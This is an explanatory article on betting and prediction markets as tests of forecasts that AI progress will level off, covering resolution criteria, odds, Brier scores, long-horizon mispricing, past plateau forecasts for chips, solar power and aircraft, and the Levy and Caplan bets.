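# Betting on when AI progress will level off: wagers, prediction markets and their track record

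## What an AI plateau is and how a bet or market can test a forecast of one

People have forecast that progress in artificial intelligence was about to stall for almost as long as the field has existed. Most of these forecasts were undated remarks in essays or interviews, so nobody can say which of them came true. A much smaller number of people have named a measure and a deadline, which makes their forecasts possible to check, and some have bet on the outcome, either against a single opponent or in a public market.

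An AI plateau is a lasting fall in the rate of progress on a stated measure. A gap of a few months between two strong models is just a pause. The measure has to be stated because people who predict a plateau can mean at least four different things.

In the plainest sense, an AI plateau is a plateau in capability, meaning that the best systems' scores on some test stop rising, or rise much more slowly than before. Scores can also flatten because of benchmark saturation. Once models answer 97 questions out of 100 correctly, their scores can rise by only three more points however much the models improve, so a flat line on a saturated test is no evidence of a plateau.

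Other forecasters expect the supply of an input (chips, electricity, training data or money) to stop growing, and infer that AI capability will stop growing too. That inference may be wrong, since researchers may find ways to get more out of the same chips.

A forecast of an AI winter, in which funding for AI and interest in it both collapse, is different from a forecast of a technical plateau. Investors can abandon a technology that is still improving if they paid too much for it.

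Finally, some people mean by a plateau that the economic effects will fail to appear. The economist Chad Syverson (2026) writes that a few case studies show convincingly that AI has raised productivity in particular businesses, but thinks it is too early to know whether it has done so across the whole economy.

AI capability, investment and economic impact can easily level off at different times. Suppose that in 2028 the share prices of AI companies halve, builders cancel their data centres and national productivity figures do not move, but models running on the chips already in place keep improving on every test. Someone who said in 2026 that "AI will plateau" would be right about investment and the economy but wrong about capability. They and their critics would probably disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

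### Making the forecast testable

A bet on the forecast "AI progress will slow in the next few years" needs a measure, a threshold, an exact date and an agreed judge. Without a measure, each side can pick the chart that suits it. Without a threshold, any dip counts as slowing, and without an exact date, the forecaster can always say the slowdown is still coming. Without an agreed judge, the two sides will argue about the result as they did about the forecast.

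A repaired version might read: "The best score on Index Z will rise by less than 10 points between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, after rising 20 points in the two years before, going by the figures on the publisher's website on 31 January 2029." Forecasters call the written rules that decide who has won the resolution criteria. These rules still leave gaps, because the publisher might abandon or rescale the index, or a company might keep its best model private. The new wording is also much narrower than the old, so a sceptic could lose on Index Z and still be right about what they originally meant.

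Because a plateau has to be lasting, nobody can tell it from a pause until some time after it begins, whereas a chess match has a result on the day. The criteria therefore have to specify how long to observe progress, and whether "by 2027" means that the slowdown has started by then or that the judge has confirmed it by then.

An old bet shows how much the detailed terms can matter. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who converse with it would take it for a human. Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) gave only high-level rules and left the detailed procedure to a future committee. Two forecasting sites have since asked their users who will win. In 2025 the 524 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put Kurzweil's chance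 at 85%. Traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* put it at 60%, in a market that pays "yes" only if the foundation running the bet announces that Kurzweil has won. Some of the gap may come from that clause and some from the different crowds, but two numbers are not enough to separate the effects. Still, a 25-point difference on nominally the same question is a good reason to check the exact terms.

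### Odds, break-even probability and the Brier score

Suppose Ann and Ben have agreed on a definition of a plateau, and Ann bets $100 against Ben's $300 that one will occur. If Ann's probability of a plateau is p, her expected gain in dollars is 300p − 100(1 − p), which is zero at her break-even probability of 25%. In general, a bettor's break-even probability is their own stake divided by the sum of both stakes.

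If Ann thinks a plateau has a 40% chance, she expects to gain 0.4 × 300 − 0.6 × 100 = $60. Ben, who puts it at 10%, also expects to gain $60, since 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60. Both expect to gain because the break-even probability lies between their two beliefs, so each thinks the other is making a mistake.

A bet gives only limited information about a person's forecast. Ann has shown that her probability is above 25%, but not whether it is 26% or 90%. An even-money bet has a break-even point of 50%, so a person who gives a plateau a 30% chance should turn it down, and refusing doesn't mean they were bluffing. The result is also weak evidence of who judged the odds better. If no plateau comes, Ben wins the money, but Ann's estimate may still have been sound, since an event with a 40% chance fails to happen 60% of the time.

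Judging forecasters requires many questions and a way to score the answers. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a plateau a 20% chance scores 0.04 if none comes and 0.64 if one does. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

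Suppose three people forecast ten separate events, two of which happen. The first says 20% each time and averages (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. The second says 0% each time, scores 0 on eight events and 1 on two, and averages 0.20. The third says 50% each time and averages 0.25. The first forecaster has the lowest, and therefore best, score because of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest, since someone who believes the probability is q gets the best expected score by stating q.

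Plateau forecasts don't fit this scheme well. A single surprise could decide most of ten yearly questions about whether AI progress will slow, so they are not ten independent trials.

### Where people place such bets

Two people can bet privately on terms they agree on, as the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage did. Private bets cost nothing to set up and allow any odds. But they depend on trust, and because bettors choose their opponents, a record of wins is hard to interpret. The economist Bryan Caplan has won nearly all of several dozen bets, but a writer at Econlib who usually agreed with him said many of them were lopsided because his opponents had taken foolish positions.

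Long Bets is a refereed betting service run by the Long Now Foundation, an American nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking. It opened in 2002 with the Kurzweil–Kapor wager as its first bet. A predictor pays $50 to publish a prediction on a matter of social or scientific importance, together with an argument for it, and a challenger may then turn it into a bet. The minimum term is two years, the minimum stake is $200 a side, and the odds are always even. The foundation decides who won unless both bettors are alive at the end and agree. The money goes to the winner's chosen charity, which keeps the service clear of American gambling law. Even odds are a serious restriction for bets on an AI plateau, because someone who gives a plateau a 30% chance when everyone around them says 5% has no sensible way to bet on that view there.

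In a prediction market, the price changes as people trade. The exchange takes in one dollar and issues two contracts, a "yes" that pays $1 if the event happens and a "no" that pays $1 if it does not. If "yes" trades at 25 cents and "no" at 75, the odds are the same as Ann and Ben's, and one can read the "yes" price as a rough probability of 25%.

Manifold runs such markets in play money and lets anyone create a question, so it can cover topics that no commercial exchange would list. The two big real-money exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, settle outcomes very differently. At Kalshi, a staff member decides, as the blogger Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Polymarket relies on holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Anyone may propose an outcome, which stands if nobody disputes it within two hours. A disputed outcome can go to a vote of the holders, in which the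 losing side forfeits money to the winning side. The hope is that voters, in trying to guess how the others will vote, will choose the true outcome.

Metaculus users enter a probability or a range of dates, and the site combines their answers. Because they do not trade, they do not have to lock up any money, which matters for questions that run for years.

Real-money prediction markets have drawn enormous trading volume, but mostly on subjects other than AI. The head of FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts and so competes with these markets, analysed them in Asterisk (2026). Sport made up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading. There were dozens of AI markets, with about $25 million in volume, on questions such as which laboratory would have the top model on a given date. Kalshi's weekly version of that question uses Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. The same analysis found that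 heavier trading was associated with better accuracy only in markets that ran for 90 days or more. Alexander listed "Will the AI bubble pop?" and "Will scaling get us all the way to AGI?" among the questions that important disagreements depend on and that the exchanges may be failing to ask. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks.) Contracts on an AI crash exist, but they test for a plateau in the investment sense, not in capability.

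### Reading a date from several prices

One contract gives a probability by one deadline. Several contracts on the same event with different deadlines give a forecast of timing.

Suppose a contract on "plateau by the end of 2027" trades at 10 cents and one on "plateau by the end of 2029" trades at 25 cents. A plateau in 2027 would make both contracts pay, so the later one should never be cheaper. If it were, a trader could buy it and sell the earlier one with no risk of losing money. The 15-cent difference between the two prices implies a 15% chance, as of today, that the plateau will arrive in 2028 or 2029.

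Suppose market prices imply a 10% chance of an AI plateau by the end of 2027 and a 25% chance by the end of 2029. If 2027 ends without a plateau, 10 of 100 possible futures are ruled out. Of the remaining 90, 15 have a plateau in the next two years, so the chance is 15/90, or about 17%. That is close to 9% a year if the chance is the same each year. In the other 75 futures, a plateau comes after 2029 or never, and these two prices don't show how likely each case is.

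Actual AI markets rarely form such a neat ladder. The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year. Manifold's traders gave even odds on whether AGI would arrive before or after 2036. These odds shouldn't be joined into one curve, because the first are for a company's announcement and the second are for AGI's actual arrival. Metaculus asks forecasters for the date directly. In 2025 their median for an AI passing a long, adversarial Turing test was April 2029, with a range from September 2026 to December 2033.

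### Why long contracts misprice

All of this treats a price of 25 cents as a probability of 25%. That is about right for a contract that settles next week, but it can be badly off for one that settles in three years, for a reason unrelated to anyone's opinion of AI.

Suppose most traders are certain that no plateau will come by the end of 2029, three years away. They expect a "no" contract to pay a dollar then. If money can earn 5% a year elsewhere and the exchange pays no interest, that dollar is worth 1/1.05³ today, or about 86 cents. A trader who pays 90 cents for the contract gains 11% over three years but could have earned nearly 16% elsewhere, so these traders have no reason to bid more than 86 cents for "no". Since a "yes" and a "no" together cost a dollar, the "yes" can stay near 14 cents. Selling a "yes" that one does not own has the same problem, because the seller has to lock up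 the dollar that backs it. A few traders who like long shots are enough to hold the "yes" side.

A contract can trade below the probability of its outcome because bettors have to wait for the payout. In 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. Bettors placed about $3.3 million on it, and "no" paid 5.5% a year, according to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026). Gebele and Matthes point out in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) that "no" sat at about 96 cents for months, a price consistent with near certainty. They write the price as the probability multiplied by a discount for the time until the exchange pays out, and they estimate the discount from Polymarket contracts that stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week. Such contracts tended to trade lower the further off their settlement was, and correcting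 for the discount removed roughly 48% to 88% of that tendency. They acknowledge that some of the measured discount may be real doubt, so the true discount could be smaller.

The discount also changes over time. Traders want cash most when they have other attractive bets to make, and Neyman (2025), in *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?*, gives the American election of 2024 as an example. As late as June, Polymarket's price implied a 6.5% chance that the Democrats would win Kentucky, when about 1% was realistic. Betting against them would have earned about 16% a year at little risk, but traders passed it up to keep their money free for other bets. A price can also jump for reasons unrelated to the event's likelihood. InGame (2026) reported that in early 2026, that year's contract on Christ's return rose from about 2.5 cents to 4.7 after a second market opened that paid out on whether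 the first would be above 5.

The same adjustment applies to the invented plateau contracts. At the end of 2026, the 2027 contract has one year to run and the 2029 contract has three. If "no" buyers demand the full 5% a year, the 90-cent price for "no" in 2027 implies a probability of 90/95.2, or 94.5%, and the 75-cent price for 2029 implies 75/86.4, or about 87%. The implied chance of a plateau in 2028 or 2029, given none before, then drops from 17% to about 8%, so interest accounted for about half of the original figure.

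More generally, the distortion pulls prices towards the middle. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) explains the mechanism, which the economist Werner Antweiler worked out in 2012. At a price of 20 cents, a buyer of "yes" ties up 20 cents and a buyer of "no" ties up 80. A two-cent error in the price is therefore worth 10% of the stake to the "yes" buyer and 2.5% to the "no" buyer, so traders on the cheaper side have more reason to take part. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found the predicted pattern in over 500,000 transactions on the former exchange Intrade, where prices were reasonably well calibrated close to settlement but clearly biased further out.

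Exchanges have started to respond by paying interest. Kalshi has paid it on open positions since October 2024, and Polymarket introduced a 4% reward on selected long contracts in September 2025. If traders earn 4% on the exchange and could earn 5% elsewhere, the most they should pay for a "no" that is certain to pay $1 in three years rises from 86 cents to about 97. When Maresca wrote, no market long enough to test the effect had finished, so the study simulated one with language models as the traders. Paying interest recovered about 83% of the accuracy lost when the horizon went from four days to two years. But the simulated bias was small even without interest, at 0.72 percentage points compared with the 4.7 to 10.9 that Page and Clemen had measured. Language models tend to follow textbook trading theory more closely than people do, so the Intrade data probably deserve more weight.

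The same problem is worse at Long Bets, because the foundation keeps half of the growth on the stakes. Gwern's essay *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* assumes that the fund earns 3% a year and shares earn 7%. On those assumptions, a bettor must be 54% sure of winning a two-year bet, or 73% sure of winning a ten-year one, before the bet raises more for charity than investing the stake in shares and donating later. Past about 18 years, even a bettor certain to win would raise more by buying shares. By February 2017, after almost fifteen years, the site had registered 29 bets.

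The economist Hanson (1990) proposed in *Could Gambling Save Science* that traders stake shares instead of cash. This would remove the problem, because the winner would collect a holding that had been growing throughout the bet.

### The case for betting, and the objections

Hanson argued that academics are rewarded for being popular and telling a good story, and seldom for being right. Hanson wanted betting markets on disputed scientific questions, with newspapers reporting the odds as the current consensus. One example was Alfred Wegener. Geologists dismissed his theory of continental drift in 1915 and accepted it only decades later. Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds implying a 20% chance that he would be proved right. Instead of ignoring or ridiculing him, his opponents would have had to either bet against him or accept that figure and what it implied about the importance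 of his research. A lone sceptic of AI progress today, or a lone enthusiast in a sceptical department, is in much the same position.

In 2012 the public editor of the *New York Times* criticised the forecaster Nate Silver for offering a bet on a presidential forecast. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied in *A bet is a tax on bullshit* (2012) that the paper should require such bets, so that pundits would lose money when they were wrong. Tabarrok coined the phrase in the title, which is now the best-known slogan for using bets to test forecasts. Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013), also by Tabarrok, added that having to agree on terms makes people think harder and say something specific. This may be the larger benefit for forecasts of a plateau, because many of them never say how progress would be measured.

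The economist Tyler Cowen feared that betting is also a tax on ideas. Caplan (2009) answered that the tax falls on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. Hanson similarly distinguished suggesting an interesting idea, which should go untaxed, from insisting that one is right.

Cowen's better objection was that the stakes are too small to matter. A well-paid professor will hardly notice losing $100, so Cowen compared small personal bets to loyalty to a sports team and suggested looking at how people spend their money and time instead. One reply is that the main stake is the bettor's reputation. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who has bet $400 on American productivity growth, told Marketplace in *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) that it was "more of a reputational bet". That seems right for public figures,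 but Cowen's point still partly holds, because people can gain reputation by betting boldly as well as by winning. A bettor who wants attention may therefore accept odds that their private beliefs do not support.

Some bets are hedges. The economist Noah Smith once made two bets with different people, arranged so that Smith could not lose, and neither revealed what Smith believed. Tabarrok replied that this is hard to repeat because most bets concern things with no asset that could offset them. That reply is weaker for AI, because an engineer whose salary and shares both depend on the boom has good reason to bet on a crash as insurance, even while thinking a crash unlikely. Hanson expected such distortions to be minor unless people's beliefs were correlated with their outside stakes, which is plausible among people who work on AI.

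Markets can also run into disputes over wording and problems with the sources used to settle them. Alexander recounts three cases. Polymarket's traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit, then argued over whether a particular jacket counted as one. Kalshi paid out on the first published audience figure for the 2025 Oscars, although the newspaper corrected it the next day. And someone at a research institute made an unapproved change to a map of the war in Ukraine just before a market was settled using it. Bets on AI face similar problems, because publishers revise benchmark scores and people argue about what counts as "AGI". Hanson advised staying close to direct observation and allowing a verdict of "too vague to judge". This helps, but it makes the questions narrower.

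The last objection is specific to transformative technology. Hanson noted in 1990 that hardly anyone would bet that technology will soon bring so much wealth that money stops mattering, even if they firmly expected it. Someone who bets on explosive AI progress gets paid in a world where an extra $100 may mean little because everybody is rich or dead, whereas a sceptic gets paid in an ordinary world where $100 keeps its usual value. Suppose the optimist values winnings at half their face value. At even odds, they need to be 67% sure (100/150) to break even, while the sceptic needs to be only 50% sure. An optimist who is 60% sure therefore won't bet, and a market without such people will price a plateau too high.

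Private bettors can partly avoid this problem by having the sceptic pay at the start and the optimist repay a larger sum later if the world stays ordinary, though the sceptic then has to trust the optimist for years. The problem hardly arises in a two-year bet on a test score, but it grows as the deadline gets longer and as the event being bet on would change more.

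## Forecasts that computer chips, solar power and aircraft would level off

Decades of later data make it possible to check old forecasts that computer chips, solar power and aircraft would level off. The three are useful to compare because their outcomes differed. Solar installations kept growing long after official projections had them levelling off, while aircraft stopped getting faster. Chips levelled off on some measures and kept improving on others.

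### Computer chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He expected this to continue for at least ten years, which would put about 65,000 components on a chip by 1975. In 1975 he forecast that the number would keep doubling every year until about 1980, then slow to doubling every two years. This forecast held up well, as the industry kept roughly to the two-year pace until about 2010.

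Later forecasts were of an outright end to Moore's law. In 2005 Moore said that transistors were approaching the size of atoms and would reach a fundamental limit in 10 to 20 years, between 2015 and 2025. Between 2012 and 2016 several forecasters, again including Moore, predicted an end around 2025. Another proposed limit was the price of a chip factory, which doubles roughly every four years and had reached about $14 billion by 2015. At some point companies may be unable to pay for the next generation. In 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, said Moore's law was dead, and a few days later Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, said it was alive.

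Transistor counts kept rising, but they took longer to double. By 2025 one of the largest processors on sale had more than 92 billion transistors. In 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, put the doubling time at about two and a half years, and at the end of 2023 Gelsinger put it at close to three. Doubling every two years multiplies the count by 32 in a decade, while doubling every three years multiplies it by only about 10. In 2005, a bet on the end of Moore's law could have meant that transistor counts would stop rising by 2025, which would have lost, or that the doubling time would lengthen to two and a half years, which would probably have won.

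Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs per second, did stall. Until about 2004, raising it was the main way to make ordinary processors faster. This worked because shrinking a transistor also cuts the power it uses, a rule that Robert Dennard of IBM and colleagues published in 1974. The power a chip uses is proportional to C × V² × F, where C is the capacitance (roughly, how much charge each switch has to move), V is the voltage and F is the clock frequency. If engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions by 30%, its area halves, C and V each fall by 30%, and F can rise by 40%. Each transistor then uses 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about 48%, of its previous power, so twice as many can fit in the same space and run 40% faster without making the chip hotter.

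In the mid-2000s engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage, because very small transistors leak current. With V fixed, the same step leaves each transistor using 0.7 × 1.4, or about 98%, of the power it used before. Because each transistor is half the size, the chip produces about twice as much heat per square millimetre. Manufacturers stopped relying on higher clock speeds and put several processor cores on each chip instead, which helps only with work that software can divide up. Single-core performance grew by 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% a year from 2003 to 2011 and 7% a year from 2011 to 2018. Performance doubles in about 20 months at 52% a year and in about ten years at 7%.

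Single-core speed levelled off while transistor counts were still climbing, even though both depended on transistors shrinking. Observers could also tell from Dennard's rule that voltage was the thing to watch, because the rule required it to keep falling.

### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes long-range projections every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. Early in 2016 the agency projected that the world would add 50 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, with growth levelling out from 2017, according to Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024). In the main scenario of the 2018 edition, yearly installations would fall to 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world installed 593 gigawatts in 2024, nearly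 twelve times the first figure and more than six times the second.

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher on electric vehicles, plotted these projections on one chart, which became famous. Each edition's projection starts from the latest actual figure, which is higher than the previous edition's, and then stays roughly flat.

In the agency's defence, its main scenario was not quite a forecast. As the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey explains in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the "New Policies Scenario" assumed that governments would keep their existing policies and renew them when they expired. It projected what installations would be if policy stayed about the same, so a higher outcome after governments adopted stronger policies doesn't show that the projection was wrong. Anyone settling a bet on such a scenario would first have to check whether its condition held.

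But it excuses only part of the error. Koomey argues that the projections didn't make sense even on their own assumptions. If policy had caused the past growth, keeping the policy should have kept the growth going. Costs should also have fallen, because the price of solar panels had dropped by 20–25% with every doubling of cumulative production. Suppose the world starts with 500 gigawatts and adds 100 gigawatts a year for 20 years. The total grows fivefold, which is about 2.3 doublings, so panels end up 40–50% cheaper. It is hard to see why annual sales wouldn't rise after such a large drop in price. Koomey had helped find arbitrary caps on wind power in an American government model, and suspected that the agency's model contained similar caps on how much solar a grid could take.

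pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) found that even the most progressive scenarios in editions of the Outlook going back to 1993 vastly underestimated solar. In the 2022 edition, the scenario in which the world reaches net-zero emissions had yearly installations peaking at 657 gigawatts in 2040. The actual figure for 2024 was already close to that, according to pv magazine. Because that scenario assumed very strong policy, weak policy assumptions can't explain why it was too low.

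The IEA also publishes five-year market outlooks that are meant as forecasts, and these underestimated solar too. PV Tech's *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?* (2019) called for them to carry a warning notice. Commercial analysts made similar mistakes. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the research firm BloombergNEF expected between 124 and 157 gigawatts of installations in 2021, and later raised this to between 160 and 209. Wood Mackenzie, another research firm, expected installations to reach no more than 120–125 gigawatts a year through 2024, but the industry passed that level within about two years. Many professionals, as well as the IEA, seem to have been too cautious about solar.

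The agency's newer projections still level off, but at a much higher rate of installation. In the two scenarios of the 2025 *Outlook* that TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* describes, additions average 540 to 650 gigawatts a year to 2035. A separate forecast from October 2025 had installations of nearly 600 gigawatts in 2025, slightly less from 2026 to 2028, and close to 700 in 2030. That forecast at least includes a specific reason for the dip, which pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) identifies as policy changes in China and the United States. It may well be right, since solar installations have to level off eventually and the earlier failures are evidence about the agency's method more than about any particular year.

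### Aircraft

The official speed record for aircraft rose from 41 km/h in 1906 to 755 km/h in April 1939, set by a German Messerschmitt with a piston engine and a propeller. Jets then raised the record, with a British Gloster Meteor reaching 976 km/h in 1945, a Fairey Delta 2 reaching 1,822 km/h in 1956, and an American Lockheed YF-12A reaching 3,332 km/h in 1965. In July 1976 a closely related plane, the SR-71 Blackbird, flew at 3,530 km/h. Fifty years later that is still the record for a crewed plane with air-breathing engines.

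*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on forecasts that growth will flatten, describes the record as three or four generations of technology. Engineers improved each generation to its limits and then replaced it with a better one, except for the last, which they did not replace. Each generation followed its own S-curve, and the long rise was several of these curves stacked together.

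Some of the limits were visible in advance, but a limit on one technology limits the overall measure only if nothing can replace that technology. The tips of a propeller move faster than the plane, so they reach the speed of sound first, and the propeller then becomes much less efficient. An engineer who knew this in 1939 could have correctly forecast a plateau for propeller planes. In 2017, a modified P-51 fighter set a piston-engine record of 855 km/h, only 13% faster than the Messerschmitt. But if the same engineer had forecast a plateau for aircraft in general, the jet engine would have proved them wrong within a few years.

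Jets ran into other problems. Air resistance rises roughly with the square of speed, and the power needed to overcome it rises with the cube, so flying twice as fast takes about eight times the power. At three times the speed of sound, the air also heats the plane's skin and the inside of its engines beyond what ordinary aircraft metals can withstand.

Higher speeds were still physically possible. The X-15 rocket plane carried a pilot at 7,274 km/h in 1967, and NASA's uncrewed, air-breathing X-43A reached 10,870 km/h in 2004. But faster planes lacked buyers. Military planes set most of the records after 1945, and air forces had less need of extreme speed once missiles and satellites could do some of the same jobs. The essay argues that a smart engineer could have worked out the speed limit of the last generation of engines, and that a smart economist could have foreseen that no country would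 pay for the next one. The economist's forecast was probably much harder than it looks now. A forecaster in the mid-1960s would have had to predict that governments would lose interest, even though Britain and France were then spending heavily on Concorde, a supersonic airliner.

The date of the plateau was also unclear at the time. The record rose by only 6% between 1965 and 1976, so the slowdown had started by 1965, but an observer in 1970 could reasonably have called it a pause because there had been gaps before. Nobody set a new official record between April 1939 and November 1945, although a German rocket plane secretly reached 1,004 km/h in 1941. Anyone settling a bet in 1944 from the official list would have wrongly concluded that progress had stopped.

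### Why failed forecasts of a plateau are so easy to find

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the solar projections second in a mock hall of fame of curves that people wrongly expected to flatten. United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling off come third. Such collections show that forecasts of a plateau can fail, but not how often they do. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* warned that anyone who doesn't choose past predictions systematically is likely to end up with the ones that were right or spectacularly wrong.

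A subtler bias would remain even if people remembered every forecast. Long-lived trends give people many more chances to be wrong about them, so a list of failures will mostly be about the few trends that lasted. Imagine ten trends, of which nine end in their second year and one lasts 30 years. Every year, for each trend still running, somebody forecasts that it will end that year. The nine short trends produce nine wrong forecasts and nine right ones, while the long trend produces 29 wrong forecasts and one right one. So 38 of the 48 forecasts fail, or 79%, even though nine of the ten trends ended within two years. The IEA's yearly editions are an example of this bias. Because they share a method, twenty of them are closer to one repeated mistake than to twenty separate ones.

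Forecasts that rapid growth would continue have also failed, though they get much less attention. In 2005 people predicted that the density of data on hard disks would keep growing at its rapid pace. But density began to level off around 2010, when its growth fell from 30–100% a year to 10–15%.

### What systematic studies found

A fairer method is to take every checkable forecast from a fixed set of documents. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied this method to 16 documents from 1964 to 2000. They contained 761 usable forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, and Mullins's team could establish the outcome of 435. A forecast counted as a success if it missed the event's actual date by no more than 30% of the forecast period, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997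 and 2003.

By this standard, 152 forecasts (35%) succeeded. The success rate for technology forecasts alone was 37%. Among methods used for more than ten forecasts, extending quantitative trends did best, at 48%, and asking experts did worst, at 16%. Nearly all the expert forecasts, however, came from a single 1964 report. The forecasts were about as likely to put an event too early as too late.

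Other studies found very different hit rates, largely because they scored forecasts differently. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average grade was 0.76, with 0.87 for forecasts about sensing, communication and computing and 0.65 for those about physical equipment. But a technology counted if any developed country had it working by 2020, so a forecast lost no marks if the technology arrived ten years early, whereas under Mullins's rule that forecast could be a failure. Kott and Perconti also note that their method can't count technologies that nobody forecast.

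The same gap appears in an older set of forecasts. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges rate the accuracy of each forecast on a five-point scale. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to steady trends in computing that forecasters could already follow in 1967.

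About 45% of the 100 forecasts came true. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, argues that Kahn and Wiener expected 90–95% of them to come true. If they had assigned 92.5% to every forecast, their Brier score would have been 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by assigning 50% to each.

These studies mostly concern whether something new would arrive, rather than whether progress would slow. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) bears directly on forecasts of a plateau. It compared Americans' predictions with what had happened since and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same did not do significantly better or worse than predictions of change, and relevant experts did no better than other people. The study is old, and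 "staying the same" is broader than a plateau, but the result suggests that the famous failures give too harsh an impression of people who forecast stagnation.

### How well simple extrapolation works

If neither optimists nor sceptics have a clear advantage, a forecaster could simply extend the trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well this works on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and milk. For every possible past date, they used only the data up to then to forecast costs in later years. This gave 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

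The method forecasts the logarithm of the cost, so that a steady percentage fall becomes a straight line. If y is the logarithm of today's cost and μ is its average yearly change over the last five years, the forecast for τ years ahead is y + μτ. In the simplest version of the model, the expected squared error is proportional to τ + τ²/m, where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the slope. The first term comes from random shocks that accumulate, and the second from error in the estimated slope. With m = 5, the formula gives 1.2 for one year ahead and 30 for ten years ahead, so the expected squared error is 25 times larger at ten years and the typical error is five times larger.

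The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, their model predicted the size of the errors well at nearly all horizons. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than the trend implied, though they had much less data for those horizons.

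Solar panels cost 82 cents per watt in 2013. The method extended their price decline of about 10% a year, which implied a price of around 15 cents by 2030. It gave a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. A forecaster with this result would have had good reason to doubt a projection of flat installations. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the method with one that also uses production volumes and found that their errors were highly correlated, so when one method's forecast for a technology was far off, the other's usually was too.

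The test has its own selection problem. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. They judged this from each technology's complete record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. They were therefore more likely to drop technologies that improved for a while and then stalled, which probably makes extrapolation look more accurate than it is. They report that their basic results changed little when they removed various data, which is somewhat reassuring. But the omission of nuclear power is awkward, because American experts underestimated its costs by a factor of about three for decades, and a forecaster who expected no progress would have been more accurate than they were.

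## Bets that a computer would not match a human: Levy's chess match and Caplan's exams

The chess master David Levy and the economist Bryan Caplan each bet that computers would stay below a human standard in a field he knew well. Levy bet in 1968 that no program would beat him at chess within ten years, and he won. Caplan bet in January 2023 that no AI would get A's on most of his exams by 2029, and by April he expected to lose. Both were sceptics betting at even money against people who studied AI, but Levy's win doesn't necessarily mean that he reasoned better.

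### Levy's ten-year bet

The bet began at a party in Edinburgh in August 1968. Levy, who was 23 and the reigning Scottish champion, had just won a game against John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name. McCarthy said that he wasn't strong enough to beat Levy, but that within ten years a program would be. By Levy's own account in Levy and Newborn's *The Levy Bet* (1982), he then offered to bet £500, worth $1,250 at the time, that McCarthy was wrong. Their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

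Levy was earning £895 a year at the time, according to *The History of Computer Chess*, so his original £500 stake was more than half a year's pay. Cowen's complaint that bettors hardly notice their losses doesn't apply here. Two more researchers, Seymour Papert of MIT and Ed Kozdrowicki of the University of California, later joined the bet against him. Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)* puts the final stake at £1,000, while according to the Chess Programming Wiki the original £500 more than doubled.

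Levy bet that no program would beat him in a tournament match within the ten years. Chess has fixed rules and a match has a winner, so the two sides had little to argue about afterwards. The standard was one man's play, though, so a decline in Levy's chess would have helped the people betting against him as much as a better program would.

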